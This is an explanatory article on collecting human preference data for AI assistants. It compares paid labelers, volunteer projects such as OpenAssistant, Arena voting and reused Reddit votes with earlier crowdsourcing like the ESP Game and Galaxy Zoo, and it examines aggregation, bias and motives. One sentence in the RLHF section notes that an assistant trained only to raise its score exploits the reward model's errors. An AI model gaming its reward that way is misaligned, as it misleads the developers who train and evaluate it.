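# Volunteer and participatory collection of preference data for AI assistants

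## What preference data is and who can supply it

Preference data records which of two or more answers a person judged better, or how the person scored them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, which learn from huge text collections to predict what comes next. A model that predicts text well may still answer questions badly, so developers train it further using preference data about its answers.

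The companies that build assistants have usually bought these judgments from paid annotators, who label data as employees, contractors or online crowdworkers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) describes several other sources. OpenAssistant, which the German non-profit LAION started in 2022, gathered its data from volunteers, who contribute without payment and know that they are building a shared dataset. Arena, a public site that began at Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects votes from people who pick the better of two anonymous answers, usually while using the models for free. The PRISM project at Oxford paid its participants, whom it recruited to represent a wide range of backgrounds.

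### From a comparison to a trained assistant

Suppose someone asks an assistant why bread dough has to rest before baking. The model writes two answers, one short and correct, the other longer and friendlier but wrong about the yeast. A person reads both and picks one. This judgment is called a comparison, and a preference dataset consists largely of thousands of comparisons, each with its prompt and the chosen and rejected answers. The dataset usually doesn't record the reason for the choice. If the person knows nothing about baking and picks the friendlier answer, that choice counts as much as a baker's.

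Training involves far more answers than people could ever read, so developers build a reward model, which learns from preference data to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

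Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that a person picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result.

Developers train the reward model by working back from people's choices to the scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The training penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given to the person's choice. In the bread example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks A and about 1.31 if they pick B, in which case training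 moves the two scores closer together. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is quicker than judging pairs, since a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. But these comparisons overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them in as separate items, so the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

The formula puts every answer on one scale for everybody. If half of a group strongly prefers answer A and the other half strongly prefers answer B, a reward model that fits their choices gives the two answers equal scores, as it would if everyone were indifferent. The scores on a contested question therefore depend on the make-up of the group.

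In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty when the assistant drifted far from the starting model, because an assistant trained only to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. A newer method, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on preferred and rejected answers. It still needs one of each for every training prompt, as Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models*, so it does not reduce the demand for comparisons.

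### The roughly 40 labelers of InstructGPT

InstructGPT gave developers a strong reason to want such data. Labelers preferred the answers of its version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but no training on human feedback. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Türkoğlu rightly adds that these figures leave out the cost of the human labels.

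OpenAI found about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. In a screening test, researchers compared each candidate's rankings and flags for sensitive text with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and graded the candidate's written answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI could not hire contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons, so the researchers instead asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

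The small number of labelers was partly deliberate. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who did the task full time and could talk with them constantly, and they answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so they couldn't see where a second would have disagreed. Labelers who did judge the same items agreed about 73% of the time.

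Only 19 of the labelers answered a voluntary demographic survey. About 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and about nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so the survey supports little more than an impression that the labelers were young and well educated.

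The contractors judged answers by instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote and revised as they went, not by a standard of their own. While labeling the training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An answer could therefore be preferred in one phase and rejected in the next even if nobody's opinion had changed. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they do not claim to have found human values in general.

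Some evidence suggests that other labelers shared the group's preferences. Labelers who produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who did. The researchers also split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But the new labelers came from the same vendors and the data was almost entirely in English, so the results apply only to people much like the original 40.

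### Cost, secrecy and narrow pools

The volunteer projects began partly as a protest against the price of preference data and against companies keeping it to themselves. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) argues that human feedback is "expensive to create and often remains proprietary", and that this confines research on aligning models with human intentions to a few well-funded laboratories.

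AI companies have, if anything, become more secretive about their annotators and preference data since InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found no account of how OpenAI selected or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. It also found that OpenAI had published no preference data from the GPT series, only two sets of comparisons from earlier, loosely related projects. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 work but has disclosed little about the scale of its later collections. Outsiders who want to know whose judgments shape a commercial assistant therefore have to rely largely on papers about systems that are no longer in use.

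The workforces those papers do disclose are small. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a system that answers questions using a web browser, reports 56 contractors, of whom the five most active supplied around half of the data. Ziems and colleagues cite the 28 in-house annotators who worked on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. In pools this small, one person's habits, such as a liking for bulleted lists, can influence the whole dataset.

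Cost also pushes developers to use fewer people. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on some of the human comparisons in a dataset and had it label the rest. They then trained larger models on these machine labels, giving more weight to those on which the small model was confident. With human labels for only 20% of the data, this method beat standard training on all the human labels. However, another reward model judged the results, and the small model still needed human comparisons to learn from. Ziems and colleagues object that machine labeling takes decisions away from contributors and gives them to whoever writes the labeling model's instructions.

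### Votes that people cast for other reasons

Researchers have also used judgments that people had already made for their own purposes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes how to turn votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, into comparisons. Each answer scores log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the person who asked the question accepted it. An answer with 15 upvotes scores 4 and an accepted answer with three upvotes scores 3, so the dataset records the first as preferred to the second. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on annotators' choices.

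The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Stanford describes it as 385,000 collective preferences over responses to questions in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice, and offers it for training reward models. A higher score alone is not enough to establish a preference, because older comments have had longer to collect votes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a comment therefore counts as preferred only if it has more votes and has not been visible for longer. For example, a comment posted at eleven o'clock with 60 points is preferred to one posted at nine o'clock with 40. If the earlier comment has the 60 points and the later one has 40, the pair yields no preference.

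The timestamp removes only one distortion. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) observes that Reddit scores reflect visibility, humor and community customs as well as helpfulness. The same paper compares sources of human preference data at different budgets, on a test set from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Models trained on SHP scored below the untrained baseline in every model family, while models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of comparisons by annotators with explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. This is a poor result for reused votes, but it does not isolate the votes as the cause, because the answers in the two datasets also differ. SHP's are comments written for a forum and HelpSteer3's are in the style of an assistant, so a model trained on SHP may lose points for style alone.

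### Unpaid, open, participatory, representative

People who discuss preference data often confuse four properties. Data is unpaid if contributors receive no money for it. A project is open if anyone can contribute without an invitation or a hiring test. It is participatory if contributors have a say in the questions or in the decisions based on the answers. A sample is representative if it matches a defined population on stated characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

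None of these implies another. OpenAssistant was unpaid and open, yet its organizers issued detailed guidelines on what a good answer looks like, and the contributors who answered its survey were mostly men. PRISM paid its participants and chose whom to recruit, because a project open to everyone cannot control who takes part. The Reddit users whose votes went into SHP were unpaid and had no say in the project, since they were voting to rate posts on a forum, not to train a model.

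Paid workers can also have a say in the data they supply. Chalkidis reports that in its 2022 work, Anthropic let paid crowdworkers raise any topic with its models and mostly interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They had more freedom in both respects than OpenAI's contractors, and arguably more freedom to interpret the terms than OpenAssistant's volunteers. Anthropic still chose helpfulness and harmlessness as the qualities to ask about.

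| Who supplies the judgments | What they get | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators (InstructGPT) | Money | OpenAI's researchers, through screening, written instructions and answers to labelers' questions |
| OpenAssistant volunteers | No money; points, places on leaderboards and a dataset that anyone can use | The project's organizers, through guidelines; volunteers rank and label within them |
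| Arena voters | Usually free use of the models | Each voter, on any grounds; the site's operators decide how votes turn into a ranking |
| PRISM participants | Money | Each participant, by personal preference; the researchers design the tasks and choose whom to recruit |
| Reddit users whose votes others reuse (SHP) | Nothing beyond the use of the forum | Each Reddit user and the customs of the forum; SHP's makers choose the rule that turns scores into preferences |

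The last column also reflects a choice of aggregation rule, the procedure that merges many people's judgments into one ranking or score. OpenAssistant combined its volunteers' rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a rule for counting ranked ballots. In SHP, the forum's vote count had already combined users' judgments before the researchers collected the data. Ouyang and colleagues, whose reward model combined the choices of all their labelers, doubt that the average is always the right target. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the judgments of labelers from that group might deserve more weight. Contributors who only pick between two answers cannot express a view on how judgments should be weighted.

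## Earlier projects that gathered labels without wages: games, citizen science and Wikipedia

Web projects had been collecting labels from unpaid people for almost twenty years before OpenAssistant started. Their contributors named things in pictures, deciphered old print, sorted galaxies by shape and worked out what pronouns refer to. The organizers could not interview or supervise thousands of strangers, so they built quality checks into the task. Anyone who collects preference data from volunteers has the same problem, but many of the old checks work only when a question has a right answer.

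### The ESP Game

In 2003, image search engines guessed what a picture showed from the text around it, and Google's first result for "car" was a map of Chicago. That August, von Ahn and Dabbish, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, put a game online in which players label images. In the game, described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), the server pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. Neither can see what the other types, and they score as soon as both have typed the same word. If one types "purse" and "bag" and the other types "handbag" and "purse", they agree on "purse" and move on to the next image. A game lasts two and a half minutes, with a large bonus for agreeing on 15 images.

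Players of the ESP Game are told only to "think like each other", which explains the name, and are never asked to describe the picture. But the picture is all the two players have in common, so the easiest way to match a stranger's word is to type something that is in the picture. The labels are trustworthy because two people who can't communicate would rarely both type "purse" unless they could both see one.

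Without restrictions, pairs would mostly agree on general words such as "man" or "picture". The game therefore makes each agreed word taboo for later pairs, who can't type it, its plural or a phrase containing it. If "purse", "bag", "brown" and "handbag" are all taboo, players have to look for something else in the image. A match also earns more points when the image has more taboo words (von Ahn, 2006, *Games with a Purpose*). The server retires an image when pairs repeatedly pass on it.

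Random pairing also makes cheating difficult. The server starts games only every 30 seconds, so friends who log in together are unlikely to be paired, and partners must have different internet addresses. A large group could still use a website to coordinate typing "a" for every image. This would sharply reduce the average time to a match, and the server could respond by pairing players with recordings of earlier games, where the trick would fail. The designers could also accept a word only after several pairs had agreed on it, although the version they tested required only one pair.

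In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, and 33 of them played for more than 50 hours each. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed 20 of the images to 15 people who had never played and asked for six descriptive words per image. For every image, these people gave at least five of the game's six labels. Another 15 people judged that, on average, only 0.1 of an image's six labels had nothing to do with it. These results are strong, but the test was easy because the researchers drew the 20 images from the 1,023 that had already collected more than five labels, which left out pictures on which players had struggled to agree. Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

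### Known answers: reCAPTCHA and Phrase Detectives

Most of the people who labeled words for reCAPTCHA were only trying to get into a website. Many sites ask visitors to type distorted text, called a CAPTCHA, because automated programs read it badly. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues replaced the usual random characters with words from scanned books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs first read each page. Visitors were then given any word that the programs read differently or that was not in an English dictionary.

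Each visitor saw a control word, whose answer was known, and an unknown word, in random order. The system recorded the visitor's reading of the unknown word only if they typed the control word correctly. Visitors couldn't easily tell which word was the test, so they had good reason to type both carefully. A person's reading counted as one vote and a program's as half a vote, and a reading was accepted once it had 2.5 votes. Two people who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were therefore enough, as were three people who agreed with each other but with neither program. In the second case, the word became a new control word. Two people were enough for about 68% of words.

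The researchers tested reCAPTCHA on 24,080 words from *New York Times* articles published between 1860 and 1970. It transcribed 99.1% of them correctly, compared with 83.5% for standard text recognition. Two professionals had prepared the answer key, which contained 189 errors before correction, almost as many as reCAPTCHA's 216. Within a year, website visitors had deciphered more than 440 million words.

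Phrase Detectives, an online game from the University of Essex, applied similar checks to a harder task. Players read a short text and decide what an expression refers to, for example whether "he" is the parrot in the previous sentence. They first learn the task on texts that experts have already annotated, and the game uses their answers to rate them. At least eight players then judge each phrase. If they disagree, four more players check each interpretation.

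*Constructing An Anaphorically Annotated Corpus With Non-Experts* (Chamberlain, Kruschwitz and Poesio, 2009) compared the players' top answers with those of two experts on 154 phrases. The players matched each expert about 84% of the time, and the experts matched each other 94% of the time. In 60% of the cases where the players and an expert differed, the expert had also marked the players' answer as a possible reading. But the players missed every phrase that describes something already mentioned, such as "a lumberjack" in "I wanted to be a lumberjack". Taking the majority answer did not correct this error, because most players made it.

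A better aggregation rule later recovered many of the descriptive phrases that majority voting had missed. Poesio, Chamberlain and colleagues (2019), in *A Crowdsourced Corpus of Multiple Judgments and Disagreement on Anaphoric Interpretation*, released 2.2 million judgments on about 108,000 phrases. On the phrases that experts had also annotated, the majority answer was right 82.9% of the time. A statistical model that estimated how well each player handled each type of phrase was right 92.2% of the time, using the same judgments. Majority voting identified only about 10% of the descriptive phrases, while the model identified 72%. A few players evidently understood these phrases, and the model gave their answers more weight.

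### Galaxy Zoo and the mistakes volunteers share

Galaxy Zoo is the best-known example of citizen science, in which members of the public do part of the work of a research project. Astronomers wanted to sort nearly 900,000 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey by shape, mainly into spirals and smooth ellipticals, but there were far too many for them to inspect themselves. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that about 100,000 volunteers made more than 40 million classifications. To take part, volunteers had to read a short tutorial and correctly classify at least 12 of 15 sample galaxies. The team kept this test easy to attract as many people as possible.

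Galaxy Zoo collected an average of about 38 classifications per galaxy, so the astronomers could measure how strongly people agreed. They discarded the data of 36 users who had repeatedly classified the same few galaxies, and counted only each remaining user's first vote on a galaxy. A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if at least 80% of its votes agreed, and the "superclean" catalogue if at least 95% did.

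The team also gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with others. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. For each galaxy i and each answer j, the procedure adds up the weights of the volunteers who chose that answer, which gives the answer's support, h_i(j). Each volunteer's new weight is then the average support for the answers that he or she gave:

w_k = (1/N_k) × Σ h_i(k's answer for galaxy i)

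Here N_k is the number of galaxies that volunteer k classified, and the sum runs over those galaxies. The new weights change the support, which changes the weights again, and the procedure repeats until the weights settle. Lintott and colleagues warn that this favors the majority, and that people can agree on a wrong answer. The weights overturned almost no classifications. They mainly pushed more galaxies over the 80% line, adding about 35,000 ellipticals to the clean catalogue but only about 2,200 spirals. Lintott and colleagues attribute this difference to spiral structure being harder to agree on.

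Comparisons with experts gave the astronomers a reason to trust the catalogue that did not depend on agreement among volunteers. Of 10,868 galaxies in the clean catalogue that professionals had classified as elliptical, the volunteers classified 10,858 the same way. The volunteers also agreed with an astronomer's catalogue about the direction of spiral arms in 99.6% of cases, and when the team checked the ten exceptions, they found that the astronomer had been wrong every time. But the volunteers also called 1,676 galaxies elliptical that the professionals had not. Many of these probably had a faint disk, which astronomers count as a reason not to call a galaxy elliptical. The instructions did not mention disks, so the volunteers were agreeing with each other about a slightly different category from the astronomers'.

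Having many people classify the same galaxy cannot correct a mistake that most of them make, so the team also tested for shared biases. The clean catalogue contained 18,946 anticlockwise spirals and 17,571 clockwise ones, which could have meant that anticlockwise spirals really are more common. To check, the astronomers showed volunteers mirror images, in which a real surplus would become clockwise but a habit of the volunteers would not change. The test revealed a significant bias toward answering "anticlockwise". The team also showed black-and-white images, because spirals are usually bluer than ellipticals and volunteers might have been judging by color. Volunteers had become more careful once the tests began, so the astronomers compared these votes with votes on mirrored images from the same period instead of with earlier votes. The share of votes for "elliptical" rose only from 55% to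 56%.

Volunteers also shared a tendency to classify distant spiral galaxies as elliptical, because the spiral arms disappear at low resolution. The public catalogue in *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) therefore gives a galaxy's type only where more than 80% of votes agree after a correction for bias. The method also worked for finer distinctions. In *Galaxy Zoo 2*, Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013) published more than 16 million classifications of the detailed features of 304,122 galaxies.

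### Peer production and Wikipedia

The ESP Game assigns players the images they label, and Galaxy Zoo shows its volunteers galaxies at random. In other projects, people decide for themselves what needs doing. Benkler (2002) called this peer production in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*. Economists had explained how work is divided by market prices or by orders within a firm, but the programmers who wrote the free operating system Linux mostly followed neither. Benkler argued that people often know better than a manager which tasks suit them. They also misjudge themselves, so nearly every successful project uses some form of peer review or statistical method to remove bad contributions.

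He gave three conditions under which peer production thrives. The work must be modular, so that people can produce its parts separately and at different times. Most parts must be small, so that someone with five minutes and little motivation can finish one. Volunteers mapped the craters of Mars in five-minute sessions, work that would normally have gone to full-time scientists. Finally, integrating the parts must take little effort, and this includes keeping out incompetent and malicious contributions. If integration takes too much effort, it fails, or whoever does it has to claim the value of the result, and then people usually lose their reason to contribute. Novels fit these conditions poorly because a plot does not divide into independent pieces.

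Volunteers have written Wikipedia since 2001. An encyclopedia suits volunteer work because people can write articles independently and contribute as much or as little as they like, from correcting a comma to writing ten pages. The software publishes most edits immediately and keeps every earlier version, so an editor can usually undo vandalism with less effort than it took to commit.

Galaxy Zoo needed volunteers to judge independently so that their errors would cancel out. Wikipedia's articles instead owe their reliability to editors who change each other's work, argue about it on discussion pages and settle disputes by citing published sources. On divisive subjects, Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires them to describe the main published views in proportion to their prominence. Two editors who disagree about abortion can therefore still agree on how to describe who holds which view and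 why.

Comparisons between AI answers fit Benkler's conditions even better than encyclopedia articles do. Each one stands alone and may take only a minute, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model combines thousands of them without an editor. But a comparison can't present both views as an article can, because the contributor has to choose one answer. Quality control is also difficult. Benkler notes that large projects can average out the contributions of outliers, meaning people who are incompetent or acting in bad faith, but averaging can also discount competent, sincere people whose preferences are unusual.

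### Agreement without a right answer

Agreement among volunteers is good evidence about facts when each volunteer is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each has a 70% chance of classifying a galaxy correctly, independently of the others. The majority of three volunteers is then right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven 92% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time and the majority of eleven 25%. More votes then make people more confident in the wrong answer. Galaxy Zoo could avoid this problem because a galaxy's shape doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the astronomers could check the volunteers' answers using expert classifications and mirror images.

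Suppose someone shows an assistant a bad poem and asks for an opinion, and there are two possible answers, one kind and one frank. Out of 100 people, 70 prefer the kind answer and 30 prefer the frank one, and nobody is mistaken. If they all vote for the answer they prefer, the Bradley–Terry model scores the kind answer higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Suppose instead that they play by the rules of the ESP Game and score only if they pick the same answer as a random stranger. Anyone who knows roughly how opinion divides will expect to match 70% of the time by picking the kind answer and 30% by picking the frank one. Those who prefer frankness now do better by voting against their own preference. If they all do so, the dataset records 100 votes to none, which the model cannot fit perfectly with any finite gap in scores. If most people privately want frankness but wrongly believe that others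 want kindness, this scoring rule could produce a unanimous vote for the answer that most of them like less.

The incentive to guess what a stranger will type does little harm when the picture shows a dog, because the best guess is "dog". It can do more harm when labels express an opinion. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to return images to the ESP Game after several months because words and attitudes change, and they suggested that a picture of Michael Jackson once labeled "superstar" might now get the label "criminal". A jury acquitted him in 2005. Two strangers who typed "criminal" would have matched on his reputation, and the game would have stored the word in the same way as "dog".

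Weighting votes by agreement can also distort preference data, even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose the 100 people judge many similar questions under Galaxy Zoo's weighting and always split 70 to 30, with the same people on each side. After one round, each member of the majority has 7/3 the weight of a member of the minority, and the majority's share of the weighted vote rises from 70% to about 84%. After three rounds it is about 97%, and further rounds bring it closer to 100%. Galaxy Zoo avoided this because its volunteers did not form two fixed camps. People with different values often form such camps, and the weighting would then discount a consistent minority's votes as if they were careless.

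Chamberlain and colleagues describe Picture This, a two-player game from 2009 in which people chose the image that best matched a search query. Its designers found that they could use one group's consensus ranking to model another's. Such a ranking is reasonable for an image search that shows everybody the same results. It is a weaker basis for an assistant's answers on religion or politics, because developers can learn little about what the minority would accept from a prediction of what most people will choose.

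Arena gives its voters no points for matching each other, but agreement still affects current preference data because developers use it to decide whose judgments to collect. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly by how often their rankings matched its researchers' rankings. Such a test excludes careless people, but also careful people whose tastes differ from the researchers', and developers can't distinguish the two groups by agreement rate alone.

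Some of the older methods avoid this problem. As reCAPTCHA did, a project can mix in comparisons with a known answer, such as two replies that are identical except that one gets a date wrong. This tests whether people are paying attention without testing their values. Much as Galaxy Zoo used mirror images, a project can also show the same two answers in the opposite order to see whether people still favor the one on the left. It can ask separately what people expect others to prefer.

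Phrase Detectives is the best example to follow for contested comparisons, because it stored every judgment and left the choice of aggregation rule until later. But real differences of opinion are hard to tell from mistakes. Players gave more than one interpretation to 64% of the phrases, but when two experts went through two of the stories by hand, they judged only about 9% of the phrases to be truly ambiguous. The statistical model that had been so good at finding the right answers detected only about a fifth of these, even with some 20 judgments per phrase. InstructGPT's training data had only one judgment for most comparisons.

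## Why people contribute without pay

People who judge AI answers without pay may want to help a cause, such as building an assistant that no company owns. They may also enjoy the task or hope to learn from it. Some may want a reputation, on a leaderboard or with a future employer, or free use of models that normally cost money. Psychologists call a motive intrinsic if the person does the activity for its own sake, and extrinsic if they do it to get something else.

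A contributor's motive can affect the data. Suppose two answers disagree about the date of a battle. A volunteer who wants a good dataset has a reason to look up the date before ranking the answers. One who wants points has a reason to do so only if a careless ranking loses points. A voter who came to use the models for free can pick either answer without checking and keep using them.

### What citizen scientists and Wikipedia editors say

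*Galaxy Zoo: Motivations of Citizen Scientists* (Raddick, Bracey and colleagues, 2013) asked Galaxy Zoo's volunteers to rate twelve motives from 1 to 7 and then pick the most important. The list came from earlier interviews with volunteers. Of the 10,532 people who picked a main reason, 39.8% chose the excitement of contributing to original scientific research. Only 2.8% chose fun, 1.6% chose learning, and 16 people chose meeting others with similar interests. Another 2.8% chose "I am happy to help", so the volunteers seem to have cared more about this particular cause than about being useful in general.

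More than a quarter chose a reason related to the pictures themselves: seeing galaxies that few people had seen, their beauty, or the vast scale of the universe. Comparing two AI answers about a tax form has much less of this appeal, so a project that collects comparisons has to rely more on its cause or on some other reward.

The respondents were probably keener than most volunteers. The researchers advertised the survey in a newsletter to nearly 175,000 registered users and offered early access to the next version of the site, and about 6% replied. They also advertised it on the project's forum, without a reward. Forum users rated community, fun and astronomy higher than newsletter readers did, although the two groups did not differ significantly in their main reasons.

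Wikipedia's editors also most often say they contribute because they believe in the cause. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, surveyed more than 5,000 of them in April 2011. Its *Editor Survey Report April 2011* (2011) found that 69% had started because they liked the idea of volunteering to share knowledge. The Signpost's *First results of editor survey* (2011) reports that this was also the most common reason for continuing, at 71%, followed by the belief that information should be free, at 69%. Softpedia's *Passion is What Drives Wikipedia Editors* adds that 60% selected "It's fun" and only 7% edited for professional reasons.

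In surveys, 60% of Wikipedia editors chose fun as a reason for contributing, compared with 2.8% of Galaxy Zoo volunteers. Much of this gap probably comes from the questions, because the Wikipedia editors could choose as many reasons as they liked, while the Galaxy Zoo volunteers had to choose one. When the Galaxy Zoo volunteers rated each motive separately, they also said that several mattered to them. Enjoyment seems to be a common reason for contributing but rarely the main one.

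Few volunteers say they want status. When Raddick and colleagues asked why else someone might be interested in Galaxy Zoo, wanting to make more classifications than others was one of twelve new reasons that together came up in only about 3% of all responses. People may be reluctant to admit to this motive, and it can affect their work. *Wikipedia editors are quite prosocial* (Bayer, 2024) describes a nine-year study, published in *The Economic Journal*, in which Wikipedia editors who cared about how others saw them may have put quantity over quality.

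Oreg and Nov (2008), in *Exploring Motivations for Contributing to Open Source Initiatives*, surveyed 300 contributors to open projects and found that those who wrote software put more emphasis on reputation and self-development than those who wrote content. Programmers can show their code to an employer, but few employers would be impressed by a record of ranking chatbot answers.

### OpenAssistant's survey

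OpenAssistant's organizers asked volunteers about their background, motives and satisfaction in a Google form announced on the project's Discord chat server. The project had more than 13,500 contributors, and the organizers received 270 answers. Kilcher and colleagues note that the method favored people who used Discord and were active at the time of the announcement, and that active contributors were more likely to answer. People who contributed briefly and left probably never saw the form.

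| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed | Disagreed or strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I'm glad I have contributed | 96% | 1% |
| It was clear what to do | 81% | 8% |
| I could always ask for help | 59% | 10% |
| The messages I rated or ranked were high quality | 59% | 11% |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62% | 10% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41% | 21% |

The volunteers were happier about having contributed than about the work itself. About 81% strongly agreed that they were glad to have taken part, but only 20% strongly agreed that the tasks were enjoyable. Many of them may have cared mainly about the cause, as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers did, but the survey does not establish this, because people can also be glad of what they learned or of the company. Kilcher and colleagues report that the stated motives were very diverse.

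The project also attracted people who were not regular open-source contributors. Of the 270 respondents, 111 had never contributed to a community project before, 110 had contributed to a few, and 44 had contributed to several open-source projects. If active contributors are also more likely to have worked on other projects, the share of newcomers among all volunteers may have been even higher.

The tasks people chose also give some evidence of what they enjoyed. Writing a first prompt was so popular that the organizers had to hold a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. At the time of release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt waiting in this lottery. Many users said they most enjoyed replying as the assistant because the topics were varied, even though this took the most effort and often required research. Volunteers who are free to choose their tasks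 therefore won't necessarily produce the mix of work that a dataset needs.

### Points, levels and leaderboards

OpenAssistant's organizers planned to use competition from the start. The slides in its *Data Collection MVP*, dated eleven days before collection was due to begin, already include leaderboards on the website. Kilcher and colleagues describe a system in which a volunteer earns points in several steps.

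1. The volunteer finishes a task and receives points for it. Harder tasks earn more, so a reply as the assistant is worth more than a new prompt.
2. Other volunteers label the message and rank it against other replies to the same prompt. A large share of the points depends on this stage. A reply can gain many more points if others judge that it isn't spam and rank it highly.
3. If others label the message as spam or vote it down by consensus, its author can lose points.
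4. The total counts toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and raises the volunteer's level, which is a mark of long service.

Volunteers earn points for each task they finish, which rewards quantity, and they earn more for assistant replies, which draws effort toward the work that takes longest. The all-time leaderboard rewards people who stay, while the daily one gives newcomers a chance to rank high. Kilcher and colleagues suggested that high scorers might later get preferential access to the more engaging tasks. Rankings are easier to rush than replies because other volunteers judge the replies, while the published description includes no similar check on rankings.

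The deferred points discourage spam and careless writing, but they also reward volunteers for writing what most other volunteers like. Suppose that 70% of volunteers prefer replies in bulleted lists and 30% prefer plain paragraphs. Two people write equally accurate replies, one in each style, and three other volunteers rank them, as OpenAssistant's published settings required. The list wins if at least two of the three prefer it, which happens about 78% of the time, so a writer who wants points has a reason to switch to lists. If most writers do so, the dataset will contain few good replies in paragraphs, and people who prefer paragraphs will often have none to rank first.

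OpenAssistant counters this to some extent with guidelines that instruct volunteers to rank replies by accuracy and helpfulness, not by personal beliefs or length. But the designers also put a progress bar below the box for assistant replies to encourage longer messages, even though the guidelines called for concise ones. Kilcher and colleagues say that the points and leaderboards, along with human moderation, improved quality, but they report no trial in which some volunteers worked without points. The dataset therefore doesn't show how far volunteers adapted their writing to please the majority, how many would have written just as much without points, or whether the points crowded out other motives by making people care less about the work itself.

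### Why Arena's users vote

Arena rewards its users directly with free use of the models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that they can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", and that they learn the models' names only after voting. Curiosity about the names gives users a reason to vote, but not necessarily to vote carefully, since any of the four options reveals them.

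LMArena, as the site's operator then called itself, argued that with "no payment or external incentive, votes come from intrinsic motivation", and that this makes them high-quality. But free access to expensive models is an external incentive to use the site, and the absence of pay shows only that people don't vote for money. The argument is still somewhat plausible, because users who only want free access can chat with a model of their choice without comparing anonymous answers, so those who do vote presumably have some further reason. One may be the chance to try unreleased models, which companies test on the site under code names.

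Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, are more skeptical. They regard free and easy access as the main attraction of such sites and note that nothing explicitly rewards a careful vote. They knew of no study of the average user's incentives, so they could not estimate how many votes are careless. Instead they took 55,000 published votes, assumed they were all sincere, and replaced some with random ones. When 10% were random, two of the three models they examined moved five places in the ranking. All three models appeared in relatively few comparisons, which makes a model's rank easier to change.

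People's behavior on these sites gives only weak clues to their motives. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that its site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, nine months after it began. This is fewer than three votes per user on average, so most users can't have treated voting as a regular hobby, though a few may have. Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs, lets users choose which two models to compare. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that 19% of the site's non-tied votes came from pairs that users had picked themselves. At least some of these users probably wanted to know which of two particular models was better.

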